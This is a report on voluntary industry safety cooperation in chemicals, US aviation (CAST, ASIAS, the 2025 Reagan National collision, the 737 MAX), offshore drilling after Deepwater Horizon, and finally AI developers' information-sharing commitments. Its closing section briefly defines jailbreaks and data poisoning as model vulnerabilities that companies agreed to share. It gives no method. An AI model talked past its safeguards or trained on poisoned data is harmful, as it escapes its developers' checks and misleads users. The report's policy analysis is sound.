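An explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people in October 1989, the month the association's members ratified Responsible Care. Another at an ARCO plant in nearby Channelview killed 17 in July 1990. OSHA proposed a process-safety rule that month, and in November Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require one. The amendments also required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write a rule to protect people living near plants.

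Much of OSHA's 1992 rule came from industry guidance. The rule requires companies to analyse the hazards of their processes, write operating procedures, train workers, maintain critical equipment, review changes before making them, and investigate accidents and near misses. The engineers' centre and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, had already published process safety guidance along these lines. A non-binding appendix to the rule refers companies to both bodies' publications.

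The EPA's 1996 rule adopted most of OSHA's requirements for the more dangerous processes. It added others that concern the public. For example, companies must estimate how far a worst-case release could spread and file a risk plan with the agency.

The rules therefore required every covered plant to do what careful companies were already doing. This probably made the rules easier to write and defend, because nobody could argue that the practices were impossible. It may also have made them less demanding. They mostly specify how companies must manage risks and let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Industry preferences are one possible reason, but it would also have been hard to set numerical limits for thousands of different processes.

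There is little sign that Responsible Care delayed these laws. The EPA issued its rule more than two years after the deadline Congress had set, but agencies often miss deadlines, and the rule was complicated.

Security is a better candidate for a case in which voluntary measures delayed a law. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a Senate committee approved a bill to require chemical plants to guard against terrorism, but the bill stalled in 2002 after the industry lobbied against it. That same year the association made security measures compulsory for its members, so it could argue that companies were already acting. Congress did not pass a chemical security law until 2006, and it let that law's programme expire in July 2023. The industry would probably have opposed the bill anyway, so the voluntary measures may have caused only part of the delay. The measures also did not cover companies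 outside the association.

The three older safety regimes were still in place in 2026. The right-to-know act still produces yearly figures on toxic releases, and OSHA's rule has changed little since 1992. But the EPA strengthened its rule in January 2017, withdrew most of the changes in 2019 and strengthened the rule again in March 2024. A year later, under a new administration, the agency announced that it would reconsider the 2024 version.

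Most of the 2024 requirements were not due to take effect until May 2027, so in 2026 plants were still largely following the older ones. One new requirement was an outside audit after a serious accident. Responsible Care had made outside audits compulsory for its members almost twenty years earlier, whether or not they had had an accident.

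## Pooling flight data and choosing safety measures jointly since 1997

The chemical industry wrote its codes without the regulator, but in American aviation the regulator helps choose the industry's voluntary measures. This arrangement grew out of a run of crashes in the mid-1990s. Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Two months later TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing 230.

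The White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997) set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal accidents by 80% within ten years. Transportation Secretary Federico Peña had called for zero accidents, but the commission considered its own goal more realistic, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007). GAO notes that this commission and another that Congress had created both wanted the FAA and the industry to identify the causes of fatal accidents together.

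The FAA, NASA and a coalition of manufacturers and airlines set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997. The Defense Department and the pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions soon joined. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described the team's methods in AeroSafety World (2007). Industry and government each supply one co-chair, and every member sends officials senior enough to commit their organisation to specific actions. Taking part is voluntary, but the team expects every member to support the measures it agrees on. Members may not pass on sensitive data without the owner's consent.

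### How the team chooses measures

CAST started with the types of accident that killed the most people. One was "controlled flight into terrain", in which the crew fly a working aircraft into the ground, usually because they don't realise how close it is. TWA Flight 514 crashed this way near Dulles in 1974.

In 1997 a team of analysts broke down ten well-documented accidents of this type, from several countries, into sequences of events. They looked for everything that people had done wrong or failed to do, including problems that the official investigators had not mentioned. For each problem they listed possible remedies and estimated how well each would work. For Flight 514, such a list might have included clearer wording for approach clearances, a better chart and an alarm that warns of rising ground. In all, the analysts identified 106 possible measures.

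A second team then judged whether each measure was practical. They asked whether the technology existed, whether anyone could pay for the measure, whether it would fit into daily operations, whether the public would accept it, and whether the industry could finish in time and without a lengthy regulatory process. This led to eight projects, each with a plan that named who would do what, by when and at what estimated cost.

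One of the projects was to equip airliners with a terrain awareness and warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. Older alarms measured only the distance straight down, so they gave little warning of a steep mountainside ahead. Some airlines installed the system voluntarily. CAST's screening favoured measures that didn't need a new rule, but in this case the FAA made the system compulsory for every airline in 2000, with a deadline of 2005 for existing airliners.

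CAST repeated the process for other types of accident. Its analysts found 192 possible measures against approach-and-landing accidents and 292 against loss of control in flight, and the second teams again reduced these to a few projects. By October 2007, CAST had completed 40 of its 65 projects.

A permanent group of analysts compares projects across accident types and tracks their adoption. It gives each past accident a severity score, then estimates how much each project would have reduced the risk of that accident. If a new alarm would have halved the risk of every terrain accident, and 60% of aircraft now had it, the group would estimate that the alarm had removed about 30% of the terrain risk so far.

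The group also estimates costs. In 2007 it estimated that accidents cost an average of $90 per flight and that CAST's plan would reduce this to $32, saving more than $670 million a year. The plan would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years. This return gave airlines good reason to adopt the measures voluntarily. But CAST left out proposals that it thought would cost a lot for little extra safety, and the companies that would have paid for them helped make that judgement.

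### The 83% fall in fatality risk

The fatality risk of American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*. Fatality risk is the chance that a person on a randomly chosen flight will die in an accident. *Fatality Risk Overview*, from the UN aviation agency ICAO, explains how CAST calculates it. Each accident counts as the share of people on board who died, so one that kills half of them counts as 0.5. CAST adds up these shares and divides the total by the number of flights, leaving out terrorism and other security events.

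Between 1987 and 2000, American airlines had 62 fatal accidents in about 118 million flights. If each accident is counted as the fraction of people aboard who died, the total is equivalent to 43.9 planes lost with everyone aboard, or one per 2.7 million flights. Nine crashes into terrain contributed 8.54 to that total because almost nobody survived them, while three fatal accidents in turbulence contributed 0.03.

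Other figures for roughly the same decade are lower. Matthews gives 73% by 2007, but this is the group's estimate of how much risk CAST's measures had removed, and it depends on the analysts' judgement of how well each measure works. Purser (2007) reports that the rate of fatal accidents fell by 65% between the three years to September 1997 and the three years to September 2007. He also gives the two rates, one accident per 2 million departures and one per 4.5 million, which imply a fall of about 56%, so at least one of his figures is probably rounded.

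Because there are so few crashes, the result is also sensitive to luck. CAST's charts average the risk over five years. At the 1987–2000 rate, there would be about 16 planeloads of deaths in five years, so one planeload more or fewer would change the result by about six percentage points. In February 2009, just after the FAA's period ended, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing everyone on board.

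Still, the improvement was large and lasting. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 13.9 planeloads of deaths in 23 years, or about 0.6 a year. That is 81% below the 3.1 a year in 1987–2000, even before adjusting for the number of flights.

CAST's contribution to this is much harder to determine. The FAA itself credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". In addition to the terrain-alarm rule, a 1997 change put scheduled flights on aircraft with 10 to 30 seats under the stricter rules for large airlines. The starting years were also unusually bad, so the rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

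Flying was getting safer all over the world. MIT's *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* reports that the chance of dying per passenger boarding has halved about every ten years since 1968. If American airlines had only matched that trend, their risk would have fallen by about 50% over the decade. The 83% fall left about a third as much risk as the trend would have. CAST may well have contributed to the difference, but so may the new rules and the bad starting years. Researchers can't easily compare members with non-members, because CAST included almost the whole industry. CAST also shared its measures abroad, and China committed to 27 of them, so it may have contributed slightly to the worldwide trend.

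### Learning from ordinary flights

CAST's first teams could study only past accidents. Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) lets an airline look for safety problems in data recorded on its ordinary flights. Aircraft record hundreds of measurements, such as speed, height and engine power. The airline downloads them regularly, and its software picks out events that exceed set limits, such as an overly steep descent close to the ground.

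An airline might discover that its crews often approach one airport too high and too fast because controllers keep them at altitude too long. Usually only a "gatekeeper", often a union pilot, can find out who was flying and ask the crew what happened, without telling their managers.

FOQA makes up for some of the weaknesses of voluntary reports. It catches mistakes that the crew did not notice or preferred not to mention, and it shows how often they happen, because the airline knows how many flights it recorded. But analysts still need a crew's own account to learn why the crew was late to slow down.

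### The shared pool and who can see it

Since 2007 the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) has allowed analysts to find patterns that a single airline could miss. According to ASIAS, they combine public data on traffic and weather with confidential flight data and safety reports from crews, mechanics and controllers. For example, one airline may see a strange terrain warning only twice a year and dismiss it as a fault. If crews from six airlines get the warning at the same point on the same approach, the approach itself may be the problem.

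The FAA pays for the system but chose MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, to hold and analyse the data. NBAA, the trade association for business aviation, says that MITRE's role as a trusted third party reassures operators that worry about privacy. NASA is a similarly neutral host for ASRS, the older reporting system.

MITRE's analysts can query the data under agreements with the companies that supply it, for purposes the program's executive board approves. An airline can't see a competitor's data, but since 2010 it has been able to compare its own figures with a de-identified average for the whole group. It can learn, for example, that its crews get more terrain warnings than average. The FAA sees combined results, not each airline's raw records.

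According to the program's timeline, ASIAS completed a study of terrain warnings in 2008, and CAST adopted three new measures because of it the following year. The pooled data now allowed CAST to act on warnings as well as accidents.

By 2019, 47 airlines, 88 business operators, five manufacturers, 12 universities and two maintenance organisations were taking part (NBAA, 2019). *Peripheral Vision* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports that the first business operators joined as full members in about 2015, impressed by how well the methods worked for airlines.

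Federal law limits both the use of the data for punishment and its disclosure. Since 2001 an FAA rule has barred the agency from using data from an approved FOQA programme to punish an airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Congress allowed the FAA in 1996 to withhold safety information that companies provide voluntarily. A 2012 law went further and exempted flight data, employees' reports to company programmes and ASIAS analyses from freedom-of-information requests. The FAA can still publish de-identified information to explain a new rule or get a hazard fixed.

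These laws don't guarantee that an airline's safety reports will stay out of court if an injured passenger sues. In 1997 a federal judge in Florida gave some protection to employees' safety reports in a lawsuit over an American Airlines crash in Colombia. In 2008 a judge in Kentucky refused to give Comair's reports the same protection.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport in 2025

CAST's next goal was to halve fatality risk again between 2010 and 2025. In the last year of that period, American aviation had its deadliest accident since 2001. On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and the helicopter was flying along a charted route over the Potomac River. A helicopter on the route's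 eastern edge could obey the 200-foot altitude limit and still pass only about 75 feet below a jet approaching that runway.

The NTSB's chair set out the board's analysis for Congress, as Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. It shows that several databases already contained evidence of the danger:

| Data | Encounters near the airport | Use before the collision |
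|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to company programmes | 85 close calls, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines reviewed their own pilots' reports |
| Collision-avoidance alarms picked up on the ground | About 15 a month from April 2023 | ASIAS had access but did not actively monitor them |
| The FAA's automatic risk-detection system | About 390 a month within one nautical mile and 400 feet vertically, from October 2021 | FAA staff reviewed the cases it flagged, mainly for rule violations |
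| Radar tracks of aircraft on two helicopter routes | 348 within 500 feet, 2018 to February 2025 | The FAA did not use them to count such encounters |

Most of these encounters were probably not emergencies, since pilots often keep a safe distance by watching each other. But Michigan Public (2025) reported that 85 of the 15,214 encounters in just over three years, or about two a month at one airport, brought aircraft within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

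Part of the problem was that no operator had all the relevant data. PSA belonged to ASIAS but could not see the FAA's radar-based data. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, did not ask the FAA for data and did not routinely analyse its own helicopters' flights. The brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. A helicopter that set off an alarm in an airliner often had no alarm of its own, so its crew might never learn of the encounter. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had set off such alarms.

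The FAA had much less excuse, because its air traffic organisation had access to almost all the data. Its automatic system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, even though pilots and controllers were reporting close calls. The reviewers concentrated on whether someone had broken a rule and usually did not check the voluntary reports.

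Controllers had recognized the danger without a database. After a near miss in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing that part of the helicopter route. Managers did neither, and members of the group recalled getting no explanation. The group also asked for danger spots to be marked on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because its chart standards used "hotspots" only for places on the ground. The FAA was also supposed to review the route every year but could not produce any record of having done so. The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the placement of the route and the failures to review it and to act on recommendations.

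Tighter confidentiality or better software would not have fixed most of this. As with the 1974 crash near Dulles, warnings had reached the FAA, but nobody with the power to change the route had acted on them. CAST's way of setting priorities may have made things worse, although the investigators don't say so. Midair collisions accounted for less than 3% of fatality risk in 1987–2000, and CAST's chart for 2000–2022 doesn't list them at all. Analysts who rank hazards mainly by past deaths will give little weight to one that has so far produced only near misses. CAST had tried to correct for this by studying incidents, and ASIAS began a study of midair collisions in 2008, but the route did not change.

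In March 2025 the FAA removed that stretch of the route from its charts. It has since used data on close encounters to look for similar conflicts at other airports, and in December 2025 it announced a single agency-wide safety management system. The NTSB also wants a public database of close encounters, prompt notice to everyone involved in one, and routine analysis of Army helicopters' flight data.

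Congress took longer to act. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, but the House narrowly rejected it in February 2026 after the Pentagon objected, according to AAAE's *House Passes ALERT Act with PAPA Provisions*. The Senate bill included better sharing of safety data between the FAA and the military (DLA Piper, 2026). In April the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, which had sections on close encounters and on notifying the people involved. The vote was 396 to 10 (AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act*, 2026).

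Negotiators announced a compromise on 7 December 2026, but Congress still had to vote on it. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), the compromise would require equipment that shows pilots nearby aircraft, limit the military's exemption from broadcasting its position and create an office to coordinate the FAA and the military. It would also have an expert panel evaluate the FAA's new safety management system.

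### The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated certification

CAST and ASIAS are a different kind of cooperation between industry and regulator from the one that failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. People sometimes cite the 737 MAX as proof that cooperation between industry and regulator is dangerous.

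Before an airline can fly a new model, the FAA has to approve its design. The agency doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it lets some manufacturers do part of the work. Boeing has a unit of its own employees who can determine, on the FAA's behalf, that a part of the aircraft meets the rules.

In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft had two such sensors, but according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020), Boeing designed the software to rely on only one, contrary to an FAA requirement.

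The FAA did not understand MCAS, the Boeing software it was approving. At a meeting in 2012, Boeing mentioned MCAS in two lines of a 482-slide presentation and described it as a minor modification that worked only at high speeds, as Insurance Journal (2020) reported from an inspector general's investigation. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to a wide range of speeds and made it much more powerful, but gave the FAA no certification documents on the change. The agency's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not, according to AIN (2020).

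House investigators found that one of the people representing the FAA inside Boeing raised concerns about MCAS within the company in 2016 but did not pass them on to the agency (Business Jet Traveler). The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the process did not ensure that Boeing's unit of FAA representatives was independent enough.

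In an information-sharing scheme, a company tells others what it knows and the regulator still makes all its own decisions, whereas delegation lets the company make some of them. Boeing's representatives were judging their own employer's product while Boeing was competing with Airbus and had a schedule to keep. INPO's evaluators at least come from other companies, which would suffer if the evaluators overlooked a danger. De-identification and limited immunity would not have solved the problem, because they encourage people to volunteer information, and Boeing already had a duty to give the FAA the information it needed to judge the design.

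Better information sharing might have helped after the aircraft entered service. The night before the Indonesian crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely. Their written report left out the most important symptoms, and the airline flew the aircraft again the next morning. But a pool such as ASIAS is best for finding patterns across many flights, and a rare fault in a new model would probably have been hard to detect that way.

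Congress responded in 2020 with a law that restricted delegation but didn't end it. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, the agency now delegates less and reviews every new member of the units that certify designs. Companies must investigate any claim that managers interfered with these employees, who can speak to FAA officials directly at any time. A manufacturer that wants to change an existing large airliner must list all new systems and planned changes in one document at the start, so that it can't as easily bury a system like MCAS in hundreds of slides.

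In July 2026 the FAA (2026) allowed Boeing to resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. It had withdrawn this authority in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. In September 2025 the agency and Boeing began issuing certificates in alternate weeks for some of these aircraft. Over the eight months before its decision, the FAA found that production quality was similar whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to fly, which is a narrower check than assessing whether the design is safe.

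The FAA kept closer control over the design of the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, and approved it in August 2026 after almost a decade of review. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls and other safety-critical areas.

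## The attempt to copy the nuclear model in offshore drilling after 2010

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the escaping gas exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that had drilled it. Eleven workers died, and about 3.2 million barrels of oil spilled. President Obama appointed a commission to investigate. Two INPO officials were due at one of its meetings that August, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said it might propose a body like INPO for the oil industry, in addition to strong federal regulation.

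### The case for an oil industry INPO, and the doubts

In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of its final report, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling saw good reasons for the oil industry to create a safety body like the nuclear industry's. Oil companies could easily afford one, and the disaster had shown that the whole industry's reputation depended on its worst members. Government inspectors would probably never match the industry's expertise, partly because companies pay more. The oil also belongs to the public, so the government could make membership a condition of permission to drill.

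The commission also listed differences that made it wary of copying INPO outright. In 2010, 26 utilities ran all 66 American nuclear sites, using a few reactor designs. Offshore, global oil companies worked alongside small independents, and they kept moving to new places and trying new equipment. Michael Bromwich, then head of the federal offshore regulator, warned that companies might not want inspectors from rival firms to see confidential technology. Executives would also want assurance that working together on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report—3* (2011), an editorial in favor of some form of self-policing, noted that regulated utilities worry less about antitrust.

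Fragmentation alone need not have stopped the oil industry from forming its own INPO. Nuclear executives told Rees that before Three Mile Island, each utility had behaved like an "independent barony". The oil industry's reliance on contractors was a harder problem. BP was in charge of the Macondo well, but Transocean ran the rig and employed nine of the 11 people who died. Halliburton supplied the cement, which had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Industry Management of Offshore Drilling* (2012) describes how this division of work makes it hard for anyone to manage the hazards of the whole operation. Peer evaluators who visited only BP could have missed much of what went wrong.

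### A lobbyist that wrote the safety standards

The American Petroleum Institute (API) already set safety standards for the oil industry, and the Interior Department had made many of them binding. But API was also the industry's main lobbyist, and industry officials told the commission that the safety standards had suffered as a result. One said the standards increasingly expressed the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet, instead of the industry's best practice. Because the government copied these standards, federal rules had the same weaknesses. When the Macondo well blew out, there were no meaningful federal requirements for cementing a well, and none for the pressure test that shows whether it is sealed.

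The officials who gave this testimony may have had their own interests, since a large company with strict internal standards could gain if the government imposed them on smaller rivals. But API's lobbying record supports the criticism. API published RP 75, a voluntary standard for safety management, in 1993. From the early 2000s it fought the regulator's attempts to require every company to have a complete safety management system, arguing for voluntary practice instead. The voluntary standard thus gave the industry an argument for delaying a law. The government made RP 75 compulsory only after the disaster, 17 years after its publication.

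The commission concluded that any new safety institute had to be separate from API. INPO, by comparison, does not lobby. Separation might not have been enough, because any association that needs its members' consent will struggle to set standards that many of them would fail. The commission therefore also wanted regular inspections by the institute's own staff and experts on loan from member companies, starting with the riskiest wells. Chief executives and boards would have to support the inspections, and companies could report their scores to their boards and insurers.

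Insurers would probably have had less influence over offshore drilling than over nuclear power. The commission reported that nuclear plants with better INPO ratings pay lower premiums, a stronger claim than the utilities' own published documents make. But it noted that the largest oil companies, including BP, could insure themselves against a major accident. Federal law also capped an offshore operator's liability for many kinds of spill damage at $75 million, with exceptions such as gross negligence, so operators had little need to buy insurance for a disaster as large as Macondo.

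### The Center for Offshore Safety

In 2011 the industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute (API). The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) partly defends this arrangement on the grounds that the center belongs to API's technical side, which is organised separately from its lobbying, and that sharing offices and administration lets the center spend more on safety. But when the government asked for comments on a planned near-miss reporting system in 2014, API and the center replied jointly, according to a notice from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics.

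In 2016 another National Academies committee repeated the advice to make the center independent. It also wanted membership to count when judging whether a company was fit to work offshore. *Beyond Compliance*, a shorter version of the committee's study, left open whether the regulator, the industry or each operator should impose this condition, and by 2023 nobody had done so.

Participation has grown, but large gaps remain. At first only deepwater operators could be full members. In early 2015 the center opened membership to every company working in federal waters, and by May 2016 it had 14 operators, six drilling contractors and 10 service or equipment firms, according to *Beyond Compliance*. It later cut its substantial annual fee to a nominal amount, which attracted smaller companies. Members accounted for 78% of the hours worked offshore in 2024, but the blog Bud's Offshore Energy found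 only two drilling contractors among them. Transocean, which ran the Deepwater Horizon, was not a member.

Nuclear utilities had faced an ultimatum to join INPO, but oil companies were under less pressure to join the Center for Offshore Safety. The government stopped deepwater drilling for only several months in 2010, whereas the American nuclear industry did not expand for three decades after Three Mile Island. The public could also do without nuclear plants more easily than without the Gulf's oil, which made up 17% of American crude production in 2013. Companies that didn't join the center lost little, because they could still use all its guidance and reports.

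The center writes guidance on safety management and set up the process for accrediting outside audit firms, but unlike INPO, it does not inspect companies itself. Members must undergo regular audits and share the results, but federal rules now require audits of every operator, so membership adds less scrutiny than it appears to. The National Academies also found that the center does not bring chief executives together to put pressure on one another. The commission had wanted this kind of peer pressure, and INPO relies on it heavily.

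Members also commit to sharing safety data, which the center publishes in combined form. Bud's Offshore Energy compared the center's reports for 2020–24 with government records and found that they included only three of 12 deaths from occupational accidents. At least six of the other nine deaths occurred at non-member companies, including four in one helicopter crash, so the gap does not mean that members hid all nine. But the center reported no deaths in 2024, when a worker had died during an operation for a member. The comparison shows that the center's figures are a poor guide to the industry as a whole, though there were too few deaths to show that non-members are more dangerous.

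### SafeOCS, a near-miss system run by statisticians

The commission wanted the industry's safety institute to collect data and look for trends. The government also set up its own system, SafeOCS. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics has worked on it since 2015 with the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the offshore safety regulator created in 2011. BSEE pays for SafeOCS, but the statistics bureau runs it independently as a neutral host, and a federal confidentiality law protects what companies submit.

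SafeOCS has two compulsory programmes and a voluntary one. Operators must report when a blowout preventer, the stack of valves meant to seal a runaway well, fails a test. They must also report failures of certain equipment that prevents accidents and pollution during production. But if a crew narrowly avoids dropping a heavy pipe, the company can choose whether to report it.

By July 2022, companies responsible for 92% of offshore production were contributing to the voluntary programme, but they were a small share of the companies working offshore. The National Academies' *Summary of Chapter Conclusions* (2023) notes that participation took more than a decade after the disaster to reach this level. Participation was much higher in the compulsory programmes, although some companies apparently failed to report problems with pollution-prevention equipment.

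Individual workers can also report directly to SafeOCS, but it receives far fewer reports than ASRS, the aviation system it was modelled on. SafeOCS keeps workers' names secret but doesn't protect them from penalties for their own mistakes, as ASRS always has. The low number of reports is only weak evidence that this protection matters, because the offshore workforce is much smaller than aviation's and many workers may fear their employer more than the regulator. In a survey weeks before the disaster, 46% of the Deepwater Horizon's crew thought some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

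The National Academies found that most offshore companies seemed reluctant to share information that might be used against them in court or released under open-records laws. They lack the legal protections that airlines have for safety data. SafeOCS compensates by keeping reports strictly confidential, but this makes the data less useful. BSEE does not know which company sent a voluntary report, so it can't discuss the problem with that company, and the published results have to be very general.

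### What the government made compulsory

In October 2010 the Interior Department required every offshore operator to have a safety and environmental management system that followed API's RP 75. Under such a system, a company has to identify its hazards, decide how to control them, train its staff and check that the controls work. A later rule required audits by accredited outsiders. Operators need one within two years of starting and then every three years (BSEE, *Analysis of 4th Cycle SEMS Audits and CAPs*, 2024). In 2016 BSEE added rules on well design, blowout preventers and production equipment, then relaxed some of them in 2018 and 2019.

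The Center for Offshore Safety influenced these rules. API's *Advancing Industry's Safety Culture* (2014) reports that BSEE adopted three of the center's guidelines, and the federal rule refers to the center's auditing documents. Adopting the guidelines saved the regulator work and made good use of the industry's expertise. But it continued the arrangement that the commission had criticised, in which an organisation tied to the industry's lobbyist supplies the content of the government's rules.

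The largest gap is in the oversight of contractors. BSEE can require a safety management system only from operators, who must check that their contractors' workers are competent. Yet in 2025 contractors worked 84% of all offshore hours and 93% of the hours in drilling and related well work, according to BSEE's *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026). Regulators in the North Sea can deal with contractors directly.

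### Whether drilling became safer

The National Academies judged that the reforms had collectively reduced the risk of a disaster but could not measure by how much. The center's indicators were mixed, and losses of well control varied too much from year to year to show a trend. Companies had also removed more than 1,800 old shallow-water platforms for economic reasons, which lowered the number of injuries and small spills regardless of the reforms.

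The clearest improvement was in safety management, which some companies had practiced voluntarily before it was required of all of them. The review attributed the improvement to this change. Even so, audits showed that companies differed greatly in how seriously they took safety management. As with INPO and the nuclear regulator, researchers cannot tell how much the center contributed and how much the new rules did.

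Recent injury figures are also ambiguous. Those for 2020–22 include an unknown number of COVID cases, so the fairest comparison starts in 2023:

| BSEE figures for federal waters | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries and illnesses leading to time off, restricted work or a transfer | 116 | 112 | 75 |
| Other recordable injuries and illnesses | 68 | 90 | 87 |
| Both kinds per million hours worked | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
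| Oil spills of less than one barrel | 438 | 330 | 297 |

Between 2023 and 2025, the rate of more serious injuries fell by about a third, but the rate of milder ones rose by about as much. The overall rate fell by only 8%. Some of the change may therefore come from how companies treated or classified injuries.

Even a large fall in injuries would be a poor guide to the risk of another blowout. In 2009, the year before the Macondo blowout, BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% in ten years, and its drilling record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent. Companies reported 79 losses of well control in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009, and none led to a spill like Macondo's. A long period without a disaster is therefore weak evidence that the reforms worked.

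### Whether the commission trusted the industry too much

The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation* objected to the commission's support for the "safety case" used in the North Sea, in which a company writes a detailed plan for controlling a facility's hazards and the regulator reviews it. The Center said this left the crucial work to oil companies. The American regulator had 55 inspectors for 3,500 facilities, far too few to check that companies followed their plans. When British inspectors examined 100 offshore facilities, they found equipment in poor condition at more than half of them.

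The commission had anticipated this worry. It wrote that the industry would not adequately reduce its risks without effective government oversight, and cited a federal programme that had let investment banks assess their own risks before the 2008 financial crisis. Snow's *Spill panel* reported that the commission wanted a regulator with political autonomy and technical expertise. This answers the worry only if the government creates such a regulator.

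The government separated safety inspections from the leasing of drilling sites, and Congress gave BSEE enough money to nearly double its number of inspectors in the Gulf. But Congress did not adopt the commission's proposal to fund regulators from leasing revenue. In 2016 the Chemical Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, found that the regulatory reforms still fell short, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB*. The Interior Department chose safety management systems over general safety cases, although it already used a process similar to a safety case to approve deepwater projects.

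In July 2026 the department reversed the separation and merged BSEE with the leasing agency to form the Marine Minerals Administration. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that people who had investigated the regulator after the disaster warned that this could weaken oversight. Senior lawmakers shared the concern (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). In August the new agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, announced that he was leaving for Halliburton, the company that had cemented the Macondo well (Patteson, 2026, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*).

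It is too early to know how the merger will affect safety. In 2023 the National Academies had seen no compelling evidence that either BSEE or the combined agency that preceded it had overseen the industry inappropriately. But a weaker regulator would do more harm in offshore drilling than in nuclear power, because offshore drilling has no peer evaluators who could catch what government inspectors miss.

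## The information-sharing agreement among AI developers

The AI industry's voluntary information sharing began with a promise to the government rather than in response to an accident. In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The second commitment in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* was to "work toward" sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards.

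The companies promised to set up or join a forum for developing safety standards. The text of the commitment says only that such a forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information about risks, so a company could keep its promise by joining one and telling its rivals nothing. The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members fund the organization through fees, their representatives sit on the board that oversees it, and it does not lobby.

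### How companies scored on their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, counting only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers answered every question independently. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

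The average score was 54%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple did worst with 13%. Four of the questions concerned information sharing:

| Question | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|
| Has it set up or joined a forum for sharing information? | 16 of 16 |
| Does it share information with other companies? | 9 of 16 |
| Does its forum share information on risks? | 7 of 16 |
| Does it share information with the government? | 2 of 16 |

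Together the 16 companies earned 34 of the 64 possible points, or 53%. All of them earned the first point because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. It was not clear that the consortium's members told one another about risks, so Wang and colleagues gave no further credit for it. Most of the seven companies that earned the third point did so through the Frontier Model Forum. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the last point, for agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

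These scores measure what companies disclose as much as what they do. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company that warned its rivals in confidence could still have scored zero. The Forum's six members averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%, but this doesn't show that membership improved their conduct. The members are mostly large companies with more staff to document their work, and four of them founded the Forum in the same month they made the commitments.

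### What the six members agreed to share

The scoring ended three months before the Forum's members made a firmer arrangement. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. They include "jailbreaks", which are ways of talking a model past its safeguards, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from.
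- **Threats** are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. A company might share a description of the attackers or their methods.
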